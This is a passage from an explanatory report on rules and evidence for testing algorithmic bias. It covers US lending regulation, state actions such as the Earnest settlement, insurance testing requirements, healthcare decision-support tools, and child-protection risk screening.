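| New York's 2024 circular letter | Insurers that use AI or outside data | The regulator expects tests before use and regularly afterwards |

### What the CFPB changed

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The old text cited *Griggs* and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's legislative history. Under the official commentary, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

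The CFPB reversed this in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July the regulation has stated that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". If the invented lender makes car loans, it no longer has to justify its two-year address rule to the CFPB. A borrower relying on the regulation would have to prove that the lender designed or applied the rule to disadvantage people of her race.

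The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover acts and practices, such as sending applicants of one race to a different office, but now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. An algorithm that showed a lender's advertisements mostly to White users could therefore create a gap that does not appear in approval figures and that Regulation B no longer clearly forbids.

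The third change bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to select participants in special purpose credit programmes. These programmes offer credit to a disadvantaged group on easier terms. They were a lawful exception to the ban on disparate treatment, so for-profit lenders have lost one way to narrow a gap between groups without changing their models.

The CFPB expected lenders to save on compliance but had no data to estimate how much, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers might have weaker legal protection or find credit harder to get.

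Lawyers for the industry were more enthusiastic. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) argues that lenders can now use advanced models with greater confidence and concentrate on "actual discriminatory outcomes". The first claim is sound as far as federal credit law goes, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The second is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows unequal outcomes unless somebody intended them.

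Regulation B still has a section on self-testing, but it does little to encourage disparate-impact tests. It keeps results confidential only if the test creates information that is not already in the lender's files, for instance by sending in people who pose as applicants, and if the lender corrects any likely violation. A regression on past loan decisions does not qualify, so a borrower's lawyers can demand the results unless another legal privilege applies.

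### The lawsuits

The NFHA challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to NCLC's description of the complaint, the NFHA objects that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comment, responded inadequately to the comments and did not properly analyze costs and benefits. The NFHA also argues that parts of the rule contradict the statute and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to act as its director. The NFHA did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued.

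On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge all three changes. The rule was evidently still in force then, and their case was only five weeks old in early December.

A win for either set of plaintiffs might settle less than they hope. If a court found only that the CFPB had not followed proper procedure, the old text would return, but the CFPB could make the change again after a longer consultation. Judges would not have to defer to the old text, since *Loper Bright* applies to both versions. A ruling that the statute itself covers disparate impact would help borrowers more, but the FTC's argument about the statute's wording makes such a ruling uncertain.

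### Why mortgages are different

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and other loans secured by a home. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* allows disparate-impact claims under that Act, and the CFPB cannot change that ruling. The new Regulation B therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans, student loans and some business credit. If the invented lender makes mortgages, its address rule can still be challenged.

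The Fair Housing Act covers disability and families with children, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not. But the Fair Housing Act omits age, marital status and income from public assistance, which the other law covers. A neutral mortgage rule that harms older applicants may now violate neither law unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed withdrawing its regulation on the subject, reasoning that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute and that the regulation had fallen behind the case law (HUD, 2026). The withdrawal was still a proposal at the end of June, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. HUD also tried to rewrite the regulation in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version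 before it took effect.

HUD says withdrawing the regulation would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. That is true of the basic right to sue, which rests on the statute and the Supreme Court's reading of it. But the regulation also sets out who must prove what at each step, and without it courts could give different answers. HUD also repeats the executive order's claim that such rules presume discrimination, although HUD explains in its own notice that a practice with an adequate justification may be lawful.

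Enforcement has weakened even where the law has not changed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), federal agencies slowed or stopped their fair-lending examinations in 2025. Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who introduced the bill, said HUD had lost 65% of its fair-housing enforcement staff. Private lawsuits only partly make up for this, because rejected borrowers rarely see other people's applications to compare with their own.

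### New Jersey and California

New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect on 15 December 2025 and cover every kind of lending. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), state officials said the rules created no new liability because they spell out how the state's existing Law Against Discrimination works. A practice with a disparate impact must be necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest", which must be genuine and not a pretext (Holland & Knight, 2026).

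The proposed rules would have required the person complaining to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The National Law Review reports that the final rules differ on this point. A lender there would do well to search for alternatives before anyone complains and to keep a record of the search. The rules offer little help with the details because their guidance on automated tools concerns employment.

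California instead strengthened supervision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act at the end of September 2026 (McNamara, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*, 2026). The act requires the state's financial regulator to examine mortgage lenders for discrimination at least once every four years (CalMatters, *AB 801*, 2026). It applies to state-supervised banks and credit unions above a minimum volume of mortgages, and to licensed mortgage companies. The regulator must ensure that a bank or credit union corrects any violation, including a discriminatory effect that no legitimate business interest explains.

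The California Senate Judiciary Committee found a serious flaw in an earlier draft, which would have had examiners look for disparate impact under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act. That law prohibits only intentional discrimination, so legislators replaced the reference with one to the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which also covers discriminatory effects.

Bankers objected that the examinations would duplicate other regulators' work and strain small banks. The final act partly addresses this by letting the regulator accept another agency's examination and examine banks and credit unions with clean records less often. The objection is also weaker while federal agencies are examining fewer lenders. But the findings stay confidential, so borrowers will not learn which lenders had problems. The act also covers only mortgages, where federal disparate-impact claims survive. It does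 not cover car loans and credit cards, for which the CFPB has abandoned such claims.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts had already shown how a state can act against a lender's model without a special law on AI. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which mainly makes and refinances private student loans, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement both sides signed, sets out the allegations and terms.

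Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. An applicant whose former classmates had struggled to repay could get a lower score whatever her own record. The Attorney General alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White ones to be refused or to get worse terms. Earnest had stopped using it in that model in September 2017. (Upstart's early grouping of colleges raised a similar concern.)

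Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, before they could submit a full application and without considering whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this rule created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin.

Human judgement was also part of the problem. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model on approval and price, and Earnest had no written policy for exceptions. The underwriters discussed their own biases in internal messages. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions made in its refinancing business.

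According to the Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or tested how particular inputs affected different groups. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any state or federal law. The settlement contains no admission, and no court ruled on the evidence. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, to keep the default-rate and college-rank variables out of its models, and to end the immigration rule.

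Earnest also agreed to test its models and automatic refusal rules every year. Certain "trigger events" require an extra test. The agreement suggests these might include a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, or a change in regulatory guidance or industry practice. At least once a year, Earnest must update an inventory of its models that records each model's training method and data, settings, dates of use and test results. For each applicant, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used the prediction, the decision and any later repayment history. An auditor could use these records to tell whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from the underwriters.

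The agreement sets no standard for passing a fairness test, such as a specific measure or a maximum gap between groups, and does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. But Earnest must report to the Attorney General for several years, so officials can question a test that looks too easy.

The legal basis of the case is less secure than it was in 2025. The Attorney General argued that using the default-rate variable violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, through it, the state's consumer-protection law. A lender facing the same claim now would cite the new Regulation B in its defense, and the Fair Housing Act could not replace the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a basis for the claim because it does not cover student loans. But the Attorney General also argued that using the variable was itself an unfair practice under the state law, and that argument does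 not depend on the CFPB.

### Colorado's tests for insurers

Insurers use models to decide whom to cover and what to charge. A 2021 Colorado law forbids them to discriminate unfairly by using outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or algorithms that use it. The state's Division of Insurance has applied detailed rules to life insurers since November 2023 and extended them to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their data and models, document how they test for unfair discrimination and report to the division.

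Those rules leave the method of testing to the insurer. A draft regulation that the division circulated in September 2023, for life insurance only, would prescribe one. Xin, Hooker and Huang were still describing Colorado's testing framework as a draft in 2026. The insurer would:

1. estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG, the variant of BISG that includes first names
2. use regressions to compare approvals and the price per $1,000 of cover, holding constant only the type and size of policy, age, sex and tobacco use
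3. investigate which outside data contributed, if a gap was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in price.

The draft's best feature is its short list of control variables, because it would prevent an insurer from removing a gap from the results by controlling for the credit data under investigation.

The thresholds are weaker. An insurer that approved 95% of White applicants and 91% of similar Black applicants would pass, although it refused Black applicants almost twice as often. Errors in estimating race could hide larger gaps. Greenwald and colleagues found a 43% understatement with BISG. An error of that size would make an 8-point gap look like 4.6 points, and the insurer would not have to investigate.

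### New York's circular letter

New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, sent insurers a circular letter on 11 July 2024 about AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. The letter interprets existing insurance and anti-discrimination law. The department expects insurers to test a system before using it, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever they make a material change to it.

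The assessment follows the steps of a disparate-impact case, except that the insurer carries out every step itself. It first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and changes the system if it finds none. Even if it finds one, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. This is close to the duty that Black and colleagues want for lenders.

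The letter suggests measures including adverse impact ratios, odds ratios for denials, standardised mean differences, significance tests and an analysis of which inputs drive a disparity. It sets no thresholds for them. New York's insurers therefore have more freedom than Colorado's draft would allow, but they must defend their choices to the regulator.

Many other states have adopted a model bulletin on AI from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which encourages testing for unfair discrimination without prescribing a method.

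### The insurers' objection

Insurers argue that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of their business. American insurance law has long allowed them to charge people different prices if their expected costs differ. Traditionally, a price is "unfairly discriminatory" when people who present the same risk pay different amounts. If average risk differs between groups, accurate prices will differ too.

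Suppose a car insurer charges every driver exactly her expected claims, which are $400 a year for low-risk drivers and $800 for high-risk ones. Three quarters of group A and half of group B are low-risk. The average price is then $500 in group A and $600 in group B. A test with a 5% threshold would flag the 20% gap, even though no driver pays more than her expected claims. Lowering group B's prices to close the gap would mean charging other drivers more.

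A gap in premiums between two groups proves little about bias, because the groups may differ in risk. The insurer can check whether it has measured that risk correctly by comparing each group's claims with its premiums. Suppose it predicted claims of $500 per driver in group A and $600 in group B, and set premiums to match. If claims came to $500 in group A but only $540 in group B, the insurer would be overcharging group B by $60 per driver, an error it would miss if it did not compare the groups.

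Colorado and New York both leave room for risk-based prices. Colorado's law prohibits a disproportionate effect only if it goes beyond what is reasonably correlated with the insurer's losses and costs, and New York accepts a legitimate explanation. Insurers therefore have a good defence for some disparities, but their case against testing for them is weak. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington rejected a challenge by an association of mutual insurers to HUD's use of disparate impact in home insurance.

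A society may forbid price differences even when they reflect accurate predictions. In 2011 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, although sex helps predict car accidents and life expectancy. Insurers had to use other information or spread the cost across customers.

### The British regulator

The United Kingdom has kept that ban but has no equivalent of Colorado's tests or the EU's special duties for credit scoring. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how lenders and insurers treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

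Firms must monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. The FCA warns in its guidance that a firm may not be acting in good faith if its algorithms embed or amplify bias and produce systematically worse results for a group, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively. This resembles the test for indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces.

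The FCA does not prescribe a measure or threshold, and customers cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself. If the hypothetical lender operated in Manchester, it would still have to investigate its 30-point gap, but it could choose how to measure the gap. A refused applicant would have to bring her claim under the Equality Act.

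## Healthcare

American hospitals that take federal money must look for clinical tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and must try to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Federal law does not place this duty on lenders. But hospitals do not have to compare results between groups of patients. From 28 December 2026, the companies that supply many of these tools will no longer have to disclose what data the tools were trained on or how well they perform.

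### The rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) spelled out what the ban means for "patient care decision support tools", in a provision numbered 45 CFR 92.210. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) sets out three duties:

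- An organisation must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It has an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the second and third duties.

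The provision covers more than AI. It applies to any printed flowchart or formula that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, and to the tools insurers use to approve treatment in advance. During the Covid pandemic, HHS investigated state guidelines for rationing care, which could disadvantage disabled or older patients without an individual assessment, and six states revised theirs.

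The provision does not cover tools for billing, fraud detection and scheduling when they are unrelated to clinical decisions. This can leave out tools such as one described by the California Department of Justice (2026), an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. The algorithm led to more double-booking for poor and marginalised patients.

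In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule because they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on 2 June, lists the provisions affected. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the rest of the rule remains in force, according to the notice. HHS can no longer use the rule against a tool that disadvantages patients because of their gender identity, but it said it would still enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age, disability and other aspects of sex.

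### What counts as a reasonable effort

When HHS judges whether a hospital has tried hard enough to identify its tools, it may consider four factors:

1. the hospital's size and resources
2. whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customised it
3. whether the developer told it about the tool's inputs or a risk of discrimination
4. whether it has a process for evaluating tools.

A large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a small practice, but neither has to obtain the developer's training data. If a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses race, or should know that it could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the developer. HHS expects hospitals to learn about such risks from medical journals, professional associations and the news. HHS had also named several types of tool that might discriminate, including those for heart failure, kidney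 stones and births after a caesarean, so a hospital would struggle to argue that it didn't know about those.

The duty to mitigate is just as flexible. Commenters asked HHS to require particular steps, such as staff training or annual reports, but HHS declined and said it would judge each case on its facts. It treats the use of race as "highly suspect" and the use of age as more likely to have a good clinical reason. A hospital might have to replace a race-adjusted formula, but may need only to show that the evidence supports using age in a particular tool.

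Hospitals objected that they do not design these products, often cannot see how they work and cannot audit them all. HHS refused to give them a safe harbour for using a tool as its developer intended. The objection is fair, and the four factors only partly address it, because a hospital cannot tell in advance how much effort will satisfy an investigator. In practice, a hospital that keeps a list of its tools, writes to its vendors and files the replies has a decent defence, even if it has never compared the tools' results across patient groups.

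### Tools without a race input

The duty to identify tools covers only those that use a protected trait, such as race, directly as an input. HHS recognised that other variables can stand in for race, but said there were too many possible proxies for hospitals to have to find every tool that uses one. The duty to mitigate applies only to identified tools, so it also excludes tools that don't use a protected trait directly.

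The hypothetical hospital whose records missed half the serious illness in group B would not have to put its model on the list if the model's inputs were past visits and diagnoses. A hospital would have to list the real algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, because it used age and sex, but those inputs have nothing to do with its fault.

The general ban still applies to these tools, and HHS says it covers discrimination by proxy. It is now uncertain how far the ban covers unintended harm, at least for race. Section 1557's protection against racial discrimination comes from Title VI, and HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in July 2026.

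### Model cards for health software

A hospital can list the tools that use race only if it can find out what data they use. A second federal rule was meant to help. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. According to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*, certified software supports care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

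Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, have had to give users 31 facts about it. These "model cards" cover who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so. When HHS issued section 92.210, it said the disclosures would work "in tandem" with that section, because a hospital could use them to learn whether a tool relied on race or another protected trait.

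In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model cards. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes a plan to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven more, including the one that contained the cards. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It added that the expected benefits had not appeared, that technology companies outside the programme had no such duty, and that removing the cards would encourage innovation.

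California's attorney general replied in a letter with evidence from an inquiry into hospitals' algorithms that began in 2022. Many hospitals had told the California Department of Justice that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and that vendors kept important details secret. The attorney general also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The attorney general argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use.

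The survey is weak evidence, because people can value transparency without reading a model card. The hospital inquiry is better evidence, because it shows that hospitals lacked the information to check vendors' claims. But it began before the cards existed, so it shows the need for disclosure more clearly than whether the cards met that need.

ONC published its final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule is milder than the proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says that the rule ends the 31 disclosures and the duty to manage risks, although a large majority of commenters opposed removing the model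 cards.

ONC was probably right that few clinicians read model cards while treating patients. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. ONC also argued that algorithm safety should be left to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. That argument is weak for bias, because the nondiscrimination rule depended on hospitals learning from developers' disclosures which tools to examine.

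Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as the blog Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital has little bargaining power over a large vendor. The blog also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool. In a Medicare pilot that used AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Records like these, broken down by patients' race, age and disability, would show whether the AI's mistakes fell more heavily on some groups.

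### What the FDA asks of device makers

The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, including software that diagnoses disease. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts more than 1,450 authorised AI devices by the end of 2025 and says that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of those cleared. The trial figure is weak evidence of how much bias testing was done, because a developer can compare groups without a randomised trial.

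Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 would encourage developers to do better. It recommends testing an AI device on data that represent its intended patients, reporting performance separately for groups such as men and women or different races, and planning how to monitor the device after release. It even includes an example of a model card. The document was still a draft in autumn 2025, and FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final. (The EU's duties for AI in medical devices start in August 2028.)

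Many predictive tools built into health record software are not subject to the FDA's device review. For those tools, the end of the model-card rule leaves section 92.210 as the main federal safeguard.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Skin pigment absorbs some of this light, which can distort the estimate. Although the device has no input for race, it can fail much more often for Black patients than for White patients.

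Sjoding and colleagues showed this in 2020 by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples taken from the same patients within minutes. For readings of 92% to 96%, which doctors usually find reassuring, they counted how often the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%.

| Patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan hospital | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 other hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

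The oximeter is therefore poorly calibrated across racial groups. HHS cites a study of Covid patients in which inaccurate readings delayed recognition that Black patients needed treatment. Any model that uses oximeter readings as an input, such as one that predicts which patients will deteriorate, can inherit the same error.

The FDA's testing standard helps explain how such devices reached the market. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Two people are far too few to reveal a difference in accuracy between skin tones. A draft guidance from January 2025, which was still not final that autumn, recommends at least 150 participants and a standard scale for recording their skin tone.

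A hospital could repeat the Michigan comparison for the devices it owns without waiting for the FDA, because its records contain many oximeter readings taken close in time to blood samples.

### Race in clinical formulas

Deleting a race input can make a formula fairer or less fair, depending on why the input was there. The best-known case is kidney function, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, because measuring it directly is slow. The formula that American hospitals commonly used from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the studies behind it had higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

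The multiplier could delay treatment. Patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier would have scored about 21 with it, and could not have started building up time until her kidneys got worse. HHS says the adjustment rests on "discriminatory assumptions".

In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a new formula that does not use race. They tested it and two versions of the old formula against direct measurements in 4,050 people. The table shows each formula's median error, on a scale where healthy young adults score about 100 or more.

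| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race multiplier without refitting the formula nearly doubled the size of the typical error for Black patients. Refitting returned the error to about its old size but in the opposite direction, and made the formula less accurate for everyone else. The reversed error is often safer for Black patients because doctors will refer them to specialists sooner, but it can also lead to doses of some drugs that are too low. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between groups.

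The American transplant network told hospitals in January 2023 to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the organisation that ran the network.

Lung tests raise a similar problem. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the value predicted for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also predicted lower values for Black patients, so the same result looked healthier if the patient was Black. Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if the United States switched to equations without race, the number of Black people classified as having one kind of breathing impairment would rise by 141%, and the number of White people would fall by 69%. Annual disability payments would rise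 by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

The old and new lung function equations predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well, so accuracy is not a reason to choose one over the other. A diagnosis of impairment can bring a patient treatment and compensation, but it can also disqualify them from a job such as firefighting or make a surgeon less willing to operate.

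In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson argue for keeping some race terms because medical records can be less complete for some groups. Suppose a family history of colon cancer raises a person's risk from 3% to 9%, and one person in five has such a history in each of two equally large groups. Doctors record every case in group A but only half in group B. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is then 3.0% in group A and 3.7% in group B, because some people in group B have a history that wasn't recorded. A formula that ignores group would estimate 3.4% for all of them. If doctors offered early screening at a risk of 3.5%, that formula would miss everyone in group B without a recorded history, while a formula with a group term would include them.

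In a study of 77,836 American adults, family history predicted colorectal cancer less well for Black participants than for White ones. Adding race as a predictor improved the predictions for Black participants and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

These findings are compatible. The kidney multiplier and the older lung equations treated an average difference between groups as normal, which could make a sick Black patient appear healthy. The race term in the cancer model made up for information missing from Black patients' records. A hospital should therefore compare each version of a formula with an independent measure of health, separately for each group, and consider what happens to patients when the formula is wrong. It should also collect the missing information where possible, because a group term applies the same correction to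 everyone in the group, including people who really have no family history of cancer.

Section 92.210 does not ban race as an input, so it can accommodate this approach. HHS said that hospitals may use tools that identify and address health disparities if they do so without discriminating. But a hospital that keeps a race term must be ready to justify it, while one that drops the term may no longer have to examine the tool at all. This encourages hospitals to remove race without checking the effect. The California Department of Justice found that some hospitals had removed race from their tools but reported no assessment of whether the change affected bias.

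### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got them from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked them for bias.

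ONC's analysis of the following year's survey gives higher figures. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may not have counted evaluations in the same way, so the apparent one-year rise of 30 percentage points in bias testing may not reflect a real change of that size. Hospitals also reported on their own practice, and "evaluated for bias" could range from comparing error rates by race to talking with the vendor.

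Independent, small and rural hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. Among hospitals that used models in 2023, local testing was more common at those that belonged to a system, had higher profit margins or built their own models. Poorer hospitals that buy their models therefore depend most on what vendors tell them, and small hospitals also have too few patients in many groups to detect differences in how a model performs across them. Small hospitals that use the same model could pool their results, provided they also looked at each hospital separately.

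## Systems that make decisions about children

Child-protection agencies, schools and websites use models to help decide which families to investigate, which pupils need help and which visitors are old enough to enter. No US federal law requires agencies or schools to compare these models' results between groups. The United Kingdom requires online age checks to be fair, but its regulator has set no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.

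### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It was the first automated risk model to guide child-protection decisions. By 2021, 26 states had considered similar tools, according to an ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the screening tool works. When someone reports suspected neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the tool does not affect those. The screener reads the allegation and then runs the tool, which uses county records about the children, their parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator.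 The records include earlier reports, court and jail records, and the child's birth record, but not race. The tool scores each child in the home from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score.

If that score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to. If the score is low and there are no young children, the tool recommends no investigation, but the screener can override it without asking anyone. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides.

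Using the highest score among a family's children makes larger families more likely to be rated high-risk. If each child independently had a 15% chance of scoring above 17, a family with one child would reach the high-risk range 15% of the time, and a family with three children 39%. The real effect is smaller because siblings share many records. But reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so the effect can still widen a racial gap.

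The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more broadly as the likelihood of "harm within two years". These outcomes can differ because a child can suffer harm without being removed, and a judge can remove a child who would have been safe.

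If officials remove Black children more readily, the model will learn to predict that too. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence of this disparity from Michigan, where calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children who faced the same risk of future maltreatment. The tool's first version also had a second target, whether anyone would report the family again, which a hostile neighbour could bring about alone. Allegheny County changed that target in December 2018, according to its report *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

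Child-protection agencies that take federal money must obey Title VI, but since HHS changed its regulations in July 2026, this has meant avoiding only intentional racial discrimination. Parents with disabilities have firmer protection under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that Justice Department lawyers were examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities. In 2024 HHS issued a rule under Section 504 that barred child-welfare agencies from acting on stereotypes about disabled parents.

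### Four findings about the same kind of tool

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit research organisation, examined the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). They calculated that it would mark about a third of Black households as high risk, compared with a fifth of other households. They also objected to inputs that a family can never change, such as a parent's old jail record, and to inputs that may reflect disability, such as the use of county mental health services.

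Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated was 9 percentage points under the screeners, compared with the 20 points the tool would have produced. The gap was smaller partly because the screeners considered the allegation itself and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the main result.

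Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before adoption, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after adoption. It shrank most among the highest-risk reports, where it had been 9.2 points and fell by 6.0. The gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, although the estimate that best controls for other changes over time is only marginally significant.

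The fourth study, a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills at another agency, randomized workers' access to a risk score. Their paper, *Better Together* (2025), reports that access reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Across all risk levels, access reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise because only about 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access also reduced hospital stays for child injuries.

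These results can all be right because they measure different things. The ACLU critique concerns the tool's own labels, and Cheng and colleagues compare the tool alone with people using it. Rittenhouse and colleagues, like Grimon and Mills, compare people who have a tool with people who don't. A tool with a wide gap in its own labels can narrow the gap in people's decisions if it leads them to treat similar families more consistently.

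Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports about Black children and 1,000 about White children, and its tool marks 400 of the reports about Black children and 200 of those about White children as high risk. Before the county adopts the tool, screeners investigate 70% of the Black children's cases that it would mark as high risk and 50% of the White children's. Once the tool makes investigation the default for high-risk cases, they investigate 75% for both groups. They investigate 35% of all other cases both before and after the change.

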